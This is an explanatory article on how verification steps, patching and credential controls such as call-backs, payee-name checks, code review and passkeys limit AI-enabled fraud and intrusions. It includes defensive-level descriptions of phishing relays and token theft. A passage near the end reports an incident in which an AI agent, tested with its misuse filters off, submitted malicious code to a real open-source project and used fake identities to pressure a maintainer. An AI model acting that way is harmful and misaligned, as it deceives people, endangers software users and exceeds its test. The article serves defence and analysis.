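# How verification, patching and credential limits constrain AI-enabled cyberattacks

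## What an attack needs besides a capable model

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems or their users in which an AI model does part of the attacker's work. The model may write a message to deceive an employee, write code to break into a machine, or use a stolen password to operate an account. Models have become good at this work. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Claude Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Whether such skill leads to harm also depends on the target. Someone may check the message before acting on it, the machine may already be patched, and the stolen account may give access to nothing valuable.

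### The attack chain

Security analysts describe an attack as a chain of steps, from choosing a target to causing harm, each of which must succeed. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea from US military targeting doctrine. In its seven stages, the attacker researches the target, packages malicious code, delivers it, triggers it, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel for remote control and finally pursues the aim of the attack, such as copying files. The bottleneck is the step that takes the most resources or fails most often.

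Suppose an accounts clerk at a company receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for the next payment to go to a new account. Investigators call this business email compromise. For the fraud to succeed, the clerk must believe the email, the company must send the money without discovering that the email is fake, and the money must leave the new account before a bank can recall it.

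The same email could instead carry a harmful attachment or a link to a fake login page. If this works, the attacker gains one machine or one password. To hold the company to ransom, the attacker must then use it to reach other machines and accounts (lateral movement), gain enough control to encrypt important files, and finish before anyone intervenes. Even then, a company with a good offline backup can restore the files and refuse to pay.

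The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a payment fraud that completely deceived its victim but still failed. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had obtained a freeze on the same account a month earlier, after a similar fraud against a home buyer in Missouri, so the receiving bank was suspicious and asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

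### What the model supplies and what the target decides

A model can write a convincing message. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on conventional ones. But a click is an early step, and a convincing request for money works only if the recipient does not check it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a guidance sheet for victims and banks, advises people never to change payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient. If a clerk is asked by email to change a supplier's bank details and calls the supplier on a number already on file, the quality of the email does not affect the supplier's answer. This separate-channel check confirms the request by a route that the requester did not supply and does not control.

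A model can also contribute an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow, but the exploit works only if the target is unpatched. A patch is a correction from the software's maker that removes the flaw from any system where it is installed. An N-day is a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched. An exploit for an N-day works only against those systems, so it becomes less useful to an attacker as the patch spreads. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch when an attacker exploits it, so defenders have to stop the attack at another step in the chain.

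Hutchins and his co-authors illustrate this with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery of a malicious file and find a zero-day exploit inside it. In March the attacker returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route, which gets past the earlier detection. By June the defenders have measures in place at most stages. In all three attempts, at least one of their measures works. A zero-day changes only one stage, so an attacker who reuses everything else can still be caught at the others. Models that produce new exploits cheaply weaken this argument somewhat, because reuse was partly a way of saving money. They do not remove it, because the attacker still has to get a new exploit to the target and use the access it gives.

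Finally, a model can use a stolen credential, which is a password or other proof of identity. Checking that proof is called authentication. What an intruder can do after logging in depends on the account's permissions, such as reading a folder, approving a payment or creating other accounts. A receptionist's account may give access to a calendar and a mailbox, while a domain administrator account controls all the accounts and machines in an organisation's Windows network, so an intruder who obtains one faces few further obstacles. The principle of least privilege limits what an intruder can do by giving each account or program only the permissions that its task needs. The FBI recommends it as a defence against ransomware.

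Attackers use all of these openings, but the proportions change over time. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%, according to Underhill (2026), *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Credential abuse had ranked first in every earlier edition, over 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers think organisations' growing failure to keep up with patching explains more of the change than AI assistance does, although they expect new models to make the problem worse.

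These percentages describe only how intruders first get in. CSIS also reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. Both sets of figures can be true, because an intruder who gets in through a flaw can then use somebody's account.

### Multiplying the steps

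If every step must succeed, the chance of the whole attack is a product. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, write it as a product of conditional probabilities. For three steps:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Only clerks who believed the email get as far as a call-back, and they may be less careful than their colleagues. A failure rate measured across all staff could therefore make the call-back look safer than it is.

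In an invented set of numbers for the supplier fraud example, recipients believe the message 10% of the time, and a believed request gets past the call-back 2% of the time. Once the payment has gone out, the bank fails to recall it 50% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.1% of attempts (0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001). The table varies these figures.

| Illustrative case | Believed | Passes call-back | Not recalled | Attack succeeds |
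|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Belief triples | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Perfect persuasion | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Belief and call-back success both triple | 30% | 6% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Staff call back on only half of requests | 10% | 51% | 50% | 2.55% |
| Nobody calls back | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

Tripling the share of recipients who believe the email triples the attack's success rate, but better persuasion cannot raise that rate above 1%, because at most 100% of recipients can believe a message. In general, improving one step can multiply the overall success rate by at most one divided by that step's starting probability. The limit here is a factor of ten, but it would have been a factor of two if half of recipients had believed the original email. An AI system therefore adds little by improving a step attackers already found easy, and it can add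 the most at the step least likely to succeed.

FBI data give some support for the 50% recall rate. In 2025 the bureau intervened in 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and got 58% of the money frozen, or 61% for transfers within the United States. But these figures cover only cases that reached the bureau in time for it to act. It received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise that year, and the 3,900 interventions included other frauds too, so a 50% recall rate is probably too high. If banks recalled only 20% of payments, the starting figure would be 0.16% and the ceiling 1.6%.

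The ceiling holds on two conditions. AI must not also improve the other steps, and the controls must actually be in use.

AI's help probably won't stay confined to one step. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence staff, and found examples at every stage from research on targets to the search for sensitive documents. The count does not show how often AI helped. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed each stage separately and found that the use of AI was more uneven. Attackers were already using it on a large scale to deceive people, but most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research. AI has since become better at attacking software, as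 Mythos shows. If AI triples the chance of success at two steps in the example, the attack's overall chance of success rises to 0.9%, nearly as high as with perfect persuasion, even though no single step becomes reliable. Improving one step can also make another more likely to succeed. A sufficiently convincing email might persuade a clerk that there is no need to phone anyone, unless the company requires the call regardless of what the clerk believes.

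The condition that controls are actually used is at least as demanding. In the table, an attack succeeds about 25 times as often when staff make the call-back only half the time as when they always make it. This is a far larger increase than tripled belief causes. Patching has a similar gap. A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that surveyed organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

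The arithmetic describes only one route, and attackers often have several. If an intruder could enter through a stolen password with probability 10%, or independently through an unpatched flaw with probability 20%, the chance that at least one works is 28%. Closing the flaw lowers it to 10%. Attackers can also drop a step. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Backups do not protect against theft. The researchers' model also treats each step as either a success or a failure, but a thief who copies half a database still does damage.

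### Capability, success and harm

A model's capability, an attacker's success against one target, and the total harm across all targets are different things, though people often confuse them. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Most tests measure capability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model tries to break into a prepared system and retrieve a planted piece of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that such exercises are isolated from real networks and lack active defenders. It calls a strong score "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift, the increase in an attacker's reach, speed or success that is due to AI. A strong score is clearly not sufficient evidence, but whether it is necessary is more doubtful, because a model with a modest score might still be useful to a competent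 criminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tests can understate risk, because a model may fail at something a human partner could easily handle, or because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

Success against a given target depends on all the factors discussed above. CSIS reports that Mythos developed working exploits 72.4% of the time in testing. That figure doesn't measure whether a particular hospital runs the flawed software, whether it has installed the patch, or what an intruder could reach from the compromised machine.

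Total harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage each success does. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 companies can expect one payment on average, and has about a 63% chance of at least one if the attempts are independent. A model that reduces the effort each attempt takes can therefore increase total harm by allowing more attempts, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. A strong control at one company does not prevent this, since the attacker can move on to a company without it.

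The totals are hard to connect to AI. The FBI put reported losses from business email compromise at $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses therefore rose about 3% over two years in which models became much better at writing, which is some evidence that writing quality was not what limited these attacks. The evidence is not strong, because defences also changed and losses might have fallen without AI. The FBI attributed just over $30 million of the 2025 losses, about 1%, to attacks with AI-generated emails and cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that its AI figures could be too low. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, and a well-written email gives them little reason to suspect it.

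## Checking a request through a separate channel

In the supplier fraud described earlier, the clerk's best defence is to call the supplier on the number already on file. Replying to the email would not verify the request, because the answer would come from whoever sent it.

Companies and banks take other steps besides this call. Under dual approval, the payment system releases the money only after a second authorised person agrees. The company can hold the first payment to any new account for a day or two, which gives the supplier or a colleague time to notice a problem. The bank can also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and warn the clerk if they differ.

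A delay can help even after a victim has sent the money. In August 2025, according to the FBI, home buyers wired more than $449,000 as instructed by an email impersonating their attorneys. The buyers reported the fraud to their own bank, and the attorneys tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers filed a complaint with the FBI, it asked the receiving bank to freeze the account and learned that the full amount was still in the account, on hold.

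An extra step adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the step before. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of two approvers misses 10% of frauds. If they check separately and by different routes, both miss 1% (0.10 × 0.10). But if the second approver sees only the forwarded email and a note from the first saying it looks fine, the second might miss 80% of the frauds that the first missed. The pair would then miss 8% (0.10 × 0.80), compared with 10% for a single approver.

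### Why independence matters more than spotting fakes

In *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator tells people to look for spelling mistakes and poor grammar as signs of forgery. It also tells them to hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank and asks for money, and then to call the bank on its public number or on 159, a UK short number for reaching one's own bank. Language models make checking for errors much less useful because they rarely misspell anything, but calling the bank works equally well however convincing the fraud is.

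A short formula shows why. Let b be the chance that the clerk believes the email, s the share of believed requests that staff pay without calling, and r the chance that a false request survives a call. Then, before any attempt to recall the money:

P(company pays) = b × [s + (1 − s) × r]

Better writing mainly raises b. With r at 2%, as in the earlier example, a perfect forgery succeeds 2% of the time if staff always call, and 31.4% if they skip 30% of calls. Once an email is reasonably believable, an attacker gains more from persuading the clerk to skip the call than from polishing the email further. To do that, the email might say that the supplier's phones are down or that the deal is confidential.

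To raise r, the attacker needs something good writing cannot provide, such as control of the supplier's phone line or an earlier change to the number on file. A cloned voice doesn't help either when the clerk places the call, because the real supplier answers.

### What AI adds to a message

The best-known controlled study of AI phishing is now almost two years old. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself each got 54%, and emails the system produced with a person's help got 56%. The system's research on its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

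AI did as well as the experts in this study, but no better. It helped attackers because they could now research every person on a list, which used to take too much of an expert's time. Each group had only about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

The 4.5-fold click rate that CSIS cites from Microsoft matches the ratio of 54% to 12%, so it may come from this experiment and should not count as separate confirmation without further evidence. If it does come from this experiment, it compares AI-written emails with generic phishing. Expert-written emails had the same click rate as the AI-written ones.

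A later experiment produced a much lower rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The two results show that no single click rate describes AI phishing in general. They do not show that AI phishing became less effective, because the recipients and the emails were different.

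Persuasion research has larger samples. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

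The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or a canvasser. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

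Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants barely noticed false claims, and the correlation between the share of false claims and their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

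This last result suggests that reading carefully may not be enough to catch a fraud, although the participants were judging political arguments, not payment requests. The result on speed is more encouraging. If AI persuades by supplying more claims than a person can examine, leaving the conversation to call a known number removes part of its advantage. The experiments did not test this, because participants could not make such a call.

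AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This matters for political campaigns but does little to protect a company, because a fraudulent payment request needs to be believed only until the money is sent. Hackenburg and colleagues note a limit more relevant to fraud, which is that authentication and verification systems still control access to many of the places where AI could reach its targets.

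### Why clicks and persuasion scores do not measure losses

A click rate doesn't measure losses from phishing, because someone who clicks a link may close the page without typing anything, and a second login factor may stop an attacker who does get the password. The donation experiment comes closer to measuring a loss, but the participants gave at most £1 that they had just received to a real charity, and no employer required them to confirm anything first.

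The number of phishing messages is a poor guide to the money at stake. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with reported losses of $216 million. It received about an eighth as many complaints of business email compromise, but the reported losses were 14 times as large, at $3.05 billion. Part of the gap comes from classification, since a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent wire transfer can be counted as business email compromise.

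Complaints of business email compromise rose by about 15% between 2023 and 2025, from 21,489 to 24,768, while the average reported loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. Criminals who can write emails with little effort might attempt more frauds against smaller targets, which would be consistent with these figures. The figures could also reflect more reporting by victims of small frauds.

Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Their losses averaged about $224,000, nearly twice the overall average, but this does not show that AI makes fraud more profitable. Victims probably investigate large losses more thoroughly, so they are more likely to discover that a voice was cloned. A few large losses can also determine the average in such a small group.

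The complaints also leave out most cases in which a separate-channel check worked. A company that calls its supplier and declines to pay has lost nothing, so it may never report the attempt. Researchers would need to know how many false requests staff received, and how many they checked, to work out how often call-backs prevent fraud.

### What payee-name checks have achieved

Most of the money lost to business email compromise in 2025 went by wire transfer, CyberScoop reported, so a check inside the banking system can reach a large share of these frauds. Banks can automatically check the payee's name through a separate channel. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they belong together. The two may match, closely match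 or not match, or verification may be impossible. For a close match, the payer sees the real name on the account.

When a company checks whether a supplier's name matches an account number, the answer comes from the bank that holds the account, so the attacker does not control it. If a criminal gives a real supplier's name with the criminal's own account number, the supplier's name should not match the name on the account. But a match shows only who owns the account, not whether the owner is honest or the company owes the money.

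The UK has used such checks, called Confirmation of Payee, for longer than the EU. They cover more than 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant bank transfers, and banks complete over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The best evidence on their effect is a change in the kinds of fraud that succeed.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, divides frauds in which victims authorise the payment themselves into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, but the money goes to a criminal. In the second, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, who turns out to be a criminal. A name check can catch the first kind but is little use against the second.

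| UK losses in 2025 | Amount | Change |
|---|---|---|
| False invoices and changed payment details | £41.3 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Impersonation of a company's boss | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Impersonation of banks or police | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Frauds by the intended payee, such as fake investments | £437 million | Up 35% on 2024 |

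Losses in the first four rows add up to about £139 million. The same group of frauds made up more than half of the £420.7 million lost in 2020, so these losses have fallen by at least a third. A fall is what one would expect if name checks worked. But total losses from authorised payments rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, close to the 2021 peak of £583.2 million. Criminals may have moved to frauds that the checks cannot catch.

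The figures do not separate the effect of name checks from other causes of the fall. UK Finance says only that the checks and on-screen warnings "may help", and also credits customer education and other prevention work. Another possible cause is the rule that has required payment firms to reimburse many victims since October 2024, which gives the firms a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the PSR, found that losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. UK Finance's rising total covers a different period and a wider range of payments. The scope slide in Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* appears to exclude Confirmation of Payee from the evaluation, which would leave its separate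 effect unmeasured.

According to the regulatory news service Vixio, the PSR concluded earlier in the rollout that name checks had reduced accidental misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone.

Banks in the EU have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025. The potential benefit to customers is large. According to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying. The European results so far describe how people use the check but do not measure how much fraud it prevents.

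Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that Latvia's central bank handled 57.4 million requests in the service's first five months. It also describes a survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed name checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. An incorrect transfer may be a typing mistake, so this is weak evidence that the checks prevent fraud.

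Frequent false alarms can make payee name checks less effective. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, reported in *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* that 14% of checks gave no match and another 7% could not be completed. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is a fraud of the kind a name check can catch, and that the check catches every one. At Luxembourg's rate, 10,000 payments would produce 1,400 no-match warnings, 1,399 of them false alarms. A clerk who has seen hundreds of false alarms is likely to dismiss the real warning too.

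French data suggest that many payers go ahead despite a mismatch warning. Natixis' *Verification of Payee*, a page from a French bank, reports that 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month were matches or partial matches, and that the volume of transfers hardly changed. Some payers may have corrected the details before paying, but the published figures do not separate them from people who ignored the warning. A company can make a mismatch trigger a phone call to the supplier and a second approval, so that the clerk cannot dismiss the warning alone.

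### Help desks and code review

Requests other than payments also need checking. Suppose a caller tells a company's IT help desk that she is an employee who has lost her phone and cannot log in. If the help desk worker believes her and resets the account, she can set up a new password and a new login device. The real employee's old password or passkey no longer protects the account, however strong it was.

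The defence is the same as for a change of bank details. The agent ends the call and rings the employee on the number in the personnel records, or contacts the employee's manager through the company directory to confirm the request. Asking for a date of birth or staff number is a poor substitute, since an attacker may have found the answers online or in stolen data. For an administrator's account, the company can also require a second approval and a waiting period, and alert the account's existing devices so that the real owner can object.

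In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the American consumer goods company Clorox alleges that in 2023 the help desk of its IT contractor, Cognizant, gave login credentials to a caller who had not proved his identity. Clorox puts the damage from the resulting cyberattack at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes that it was responsible for Clorox's security. If the allegation is accurate, the attacker did not need a sophisticated deception, because the help desk staff never verified his request.

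Code review applies dual approval to software. Strangers can propose changes to many open-source projects, but a change is added only after a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, approves it. An attacker who proposes harmful code therefore needs another person to approve it before it can reach the project's users.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project in July 2026, during a test of cyber abilities on one of the institute's simulated networks. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. It had internet access, and the developer's misuse filters were switched off. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

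The fake identities could make the proposal look popular, but none of them had permission to approve it. If the project had accepted any change that three users endorsed, the agent could have supplied all three endorsements. A rule that counts approvals protects a project only if the approvers are different people and the attacker cannot create accounts that count as approvers.

### How the checks fail

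The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 because an employee checked a request through a video call that the attackers controlled. The employee, in Hong Kong, had received a message that claimed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing but made 15 transfers after the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to join the call. According to Hong Kong police, the other people on the call were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real staff.

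The employee was right to be suspicious, so being better at spotting suspicious emails would not have helped. One group of criminals had produced all the seemingly independent witnesses on the video call. The employee later discovered the fraud by contacting head office. Doing so before the first transfer, using contact details from the company directory, would very likely have prevented the loss.

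Attackers can control ordinary channels as well. If a criminal has broken into a supplier's mailbox, a reply to the supplier's genuine address reaches the criminal, who can confirm the false bank details. A criminal might also send the company a harmless-looking notice that the supplier's phone number has changed, then wait a few weeks before asking for the change of account. When the clerk calls the number on file, the criminal answers. Companies therefore need to check changes to contact details as carefully as changes to bank details, using the old contact details.

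An attacker may call a help desk pretending to be an employee, or call a victim pretending to be support staff. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and has warned of criminals who gain access by posing as a bank's support staff. Asking such a caller for proof doesn't protect the customer, because the caller can prepare false answers. The customer can avoid this problem by hanging up and dialling the bank's public number.

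Urgency gives people a reason to skip a check they know they should make. The PSR warns that fraudsters try to panic people by telling them that an account is at risk or that they will lose money if they don't act now. In a company, the pressure may seem to come from a senior manager, and a junior employee may fear the manager's anger more than a small risk of fraud. A call-back rule is easier to follow when it applies to everyone, including the chief executive, and when managers never punish staff for the delay. Some genuine payments will go out late, but a company can reduce these delays by checking suppliers' details before a payment falls due.

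Reviewers may also receive more requests than they can check carefully. A maintainer with two hours a day can give 24 proposed changes five minutes each. If AI tools multiply the number of proposals by ten, the time for each falls to 30 seconds, even if every proposal is honest. An attacker can benefit without writing more convincing code, because the maintainer reads everything less carefully. Clerks who handle supplier changes and agents who reset accounts would also have less time for each request if the number of requests grew.

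Companies and software projects can respond by having people focus on the requests that could do the most damage. A correction to a manual needs less scrutiny than a change to the code that installs updates. Organizations can also block requests by default, so that any request nobody has had time to check stays in the queue. This protects the system but causes long waits, and the people waiting will press for exceptions.

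AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer's refusal is a single case, so it does not show how often reviewers would catch such attempts. A tired maintainer with a longer queue might have approved the same code.

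## Why a stolen password may not open an account

A login system can stop an attacker even when nobody notices anything wrong. An employee might follow a link in an email and type her password into a fake copy of her company's login page. If the real page requires only a password, the attacker can then get into her account. If the company uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), the attacker also needs a second kind of proof, such as a code from the employee's phone, and some kinds of proof are much easier to steal than others.

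### Codes and push approvals

The second proof is often a short code that the employee types after her password. The company can text it to her, or an app on her phone can calculate a new one about every 30 seconds. An attacker who guessed the password, or bought it in a list of stolen ones, doesn't have the code and cannot log in.

Texted codes depend on the security of the phone network. In 2017 the German phone company O2 Telefónica confirmed that criminals had redirected text messages carrying customers' bank codes and withdrawn money from their accounts. Criminals have also persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to the criminals' own SIM card. An app that calculates the code on the phone avoids both problems.

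But a fake page can ask an employee for either kind of code as well as her password, and the attacker can pass the code and password to the real page before the code expires. The code doesn't show where she typed it, so the real page accepts it. Security specialists call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack because the fake page sits between the employee and the real one.

With a push approval, the employee's phone shows a notice and she taps to approve the login. She has no code to give away, but she must judge whether the login is her own. If she is logging in through a fake page, she expects the notice and approves it. An attacker who has her password can also trigger notices repeatedly until she approves one by mistake or to make them stop. Some systems display a number on the login page that she must enter on her phone. This prevents careless taps but not relaying, because the fake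 page can display the number too.

### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature. When the employee sets one up, her device creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the device, or in an encrypted store that she shares between her own devices. The site keeps the public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. Each later login then has four steps:

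1. The site sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it finds one, the employee unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that it covers the site's own address and the challenge it has just sent.

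In symbols, the device computes

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, address)

and the site accepts the login only if Verify(public key, signature, challenge, address) succeeds for its own challenge and address.

A fake page can look identical to the real one, but its address must differ, perhaps by a single letter. The employee may miss the difference, but the device finds no passkey for the fake address, so it signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. A recording of a genuine login also fails, because its signature covers an old challenge. A thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys. Security specialists call passkeys phishing-resistant for these reasons.

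Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed known attacks on passkeys and FIDO2, the standard behind them, and built two attacks themselves. Every attack on the passkey exchange itself required the attacker to first compromise the victim's device or be physically close to it. They assumed the cryptography is sound and covered only attacks that researchers have thought of, so the review is good evidence but not proof.

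### Stolen sessions

After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so the employee doesn't have to log in again for each page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without a password, a code or a passkey, because the login is already complete.

An attacker who relays a password and code through a fake site receives the token that the real site sends back. A passkey prevents this because the relayed login fails, but it does not stop malicious software on the employee's computer from copying the token after a genuine login. An attacker may also gain access without stealing a token, by tricking the employee into giving a malicious app permission to read her mail. Microsoft (2025) warns that such access bypasses MFA and survives a password reset.

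Companies can make stolen tokens less useful by ending sessions sooner. If a thief copies a token at a random moment, half the session remains on average, which is 15 days of a 30-day session or four hours of an eight-hour one. Four hours is still a long time for an attacker. *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by the security researcher MalwareTech, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. Much shorter sessions would help more, but people would have to log in so often that they might stop paying attention to the requests.

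Binding the token to a device is more effective. At login, the device creates a private key for the session and gives the site the matching public key. The site sends fresh challenges at intervals, and the session continues only if the device signs them. A thief who copies the token to another computer soon loses access, because that computer doesn't have the private key. This works best if a security chip holds the key, since malware might copy a key from an ordinary file. Malware on the employee's own computer can still misuse the session while she is logged in.

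A company can also accept connections only from computers that it manages and that meet its security rules. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay by the security consultancy TrustedSec, points out that a token that fails such a policy remains useless however persistent the attacker is. Checking a user's location is a weaker test than requiring proof of a particular device, because attackers can imitate the user's usual location, as Microsoft has seen them do.

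Once a company discovers a theft, changing the password may leave existing sessions open. Berladskyy and Aßmuth note that an attacker who gets in with a stolen password can also register a new passkey, which keeps working after the password changes. Staff therefore need to end every session, remove unfamiliar passkeys and apps, and revoke anything else the attacker could use. According to MalwareTech, organisations often leave stolen credentials active because replacing them would disrupt the people or programs that use them.

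### How well the methods work

The best evidence on business accounts comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which studied accounts on Microsoft's login service from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate takeovers across the whole population. By their estimate, attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.2% reduction in risk (1 − 0.0079/1.0071).

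The study was not a randomised trial. Organisations that require MFA may also have better passwords and email filters, in which case MFA accounts for less of the protection. Microsoft sells the login service that its researchers assessed.

In a second part of the study, the researchers found 7,861 accounts that had MFA and whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, so it failed for roughly 113 accounts. The table compares MFA methods, with failure rates from Meyer and colleagues.

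| Second proof | What a password thief still needs | Can a fake site relay it? | Failure rate in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | The code, from the victim or the phone network | Yes | 1.66% |
| App-generated code | The code, from the victim | Yes | 0.99% |
| Push approval | A tap by the victim | Yes | 0.97% |
| Passkey | The private key, or control of a device that holds it | No | Not reported |

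These rates depend on the kinds of attack the accounts faced. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. In a hypothetical example, login codes stop every attack that uses a guessed password but only half of the attacks that relay the code. If relays make up 3% of attacks, the codes fail 1.5% of the time. If relays make up 20%, the same codes fail 10% of the time.

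More recent figures from Microsoft describe attempted attacks. From April to June 2025, more than 97% of identity attacks were attempts to guess passwords, 2.4% were token theft by malware and 0.24% were adversary-in-the-middle attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) claims that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. With this mix of attacks, MFA could reach that figure by stopping every password guess, even if it missed a third of all other attacks.

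Rare kinds of attack can also cause most of the takeovers. By Microsoft's breakdown, 100,000 attacks would include about 97,000 password guesses and 2,400 token thefts. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 guesses and one in 20 token thefts succeeded, the guesses would produce about 10 takeovers and the token thefts 120. The breakdown does not show the actual success rates or how many of the accounts had MFA, so it cannot be used to determine whether the low failure rates of 2022 still hold.

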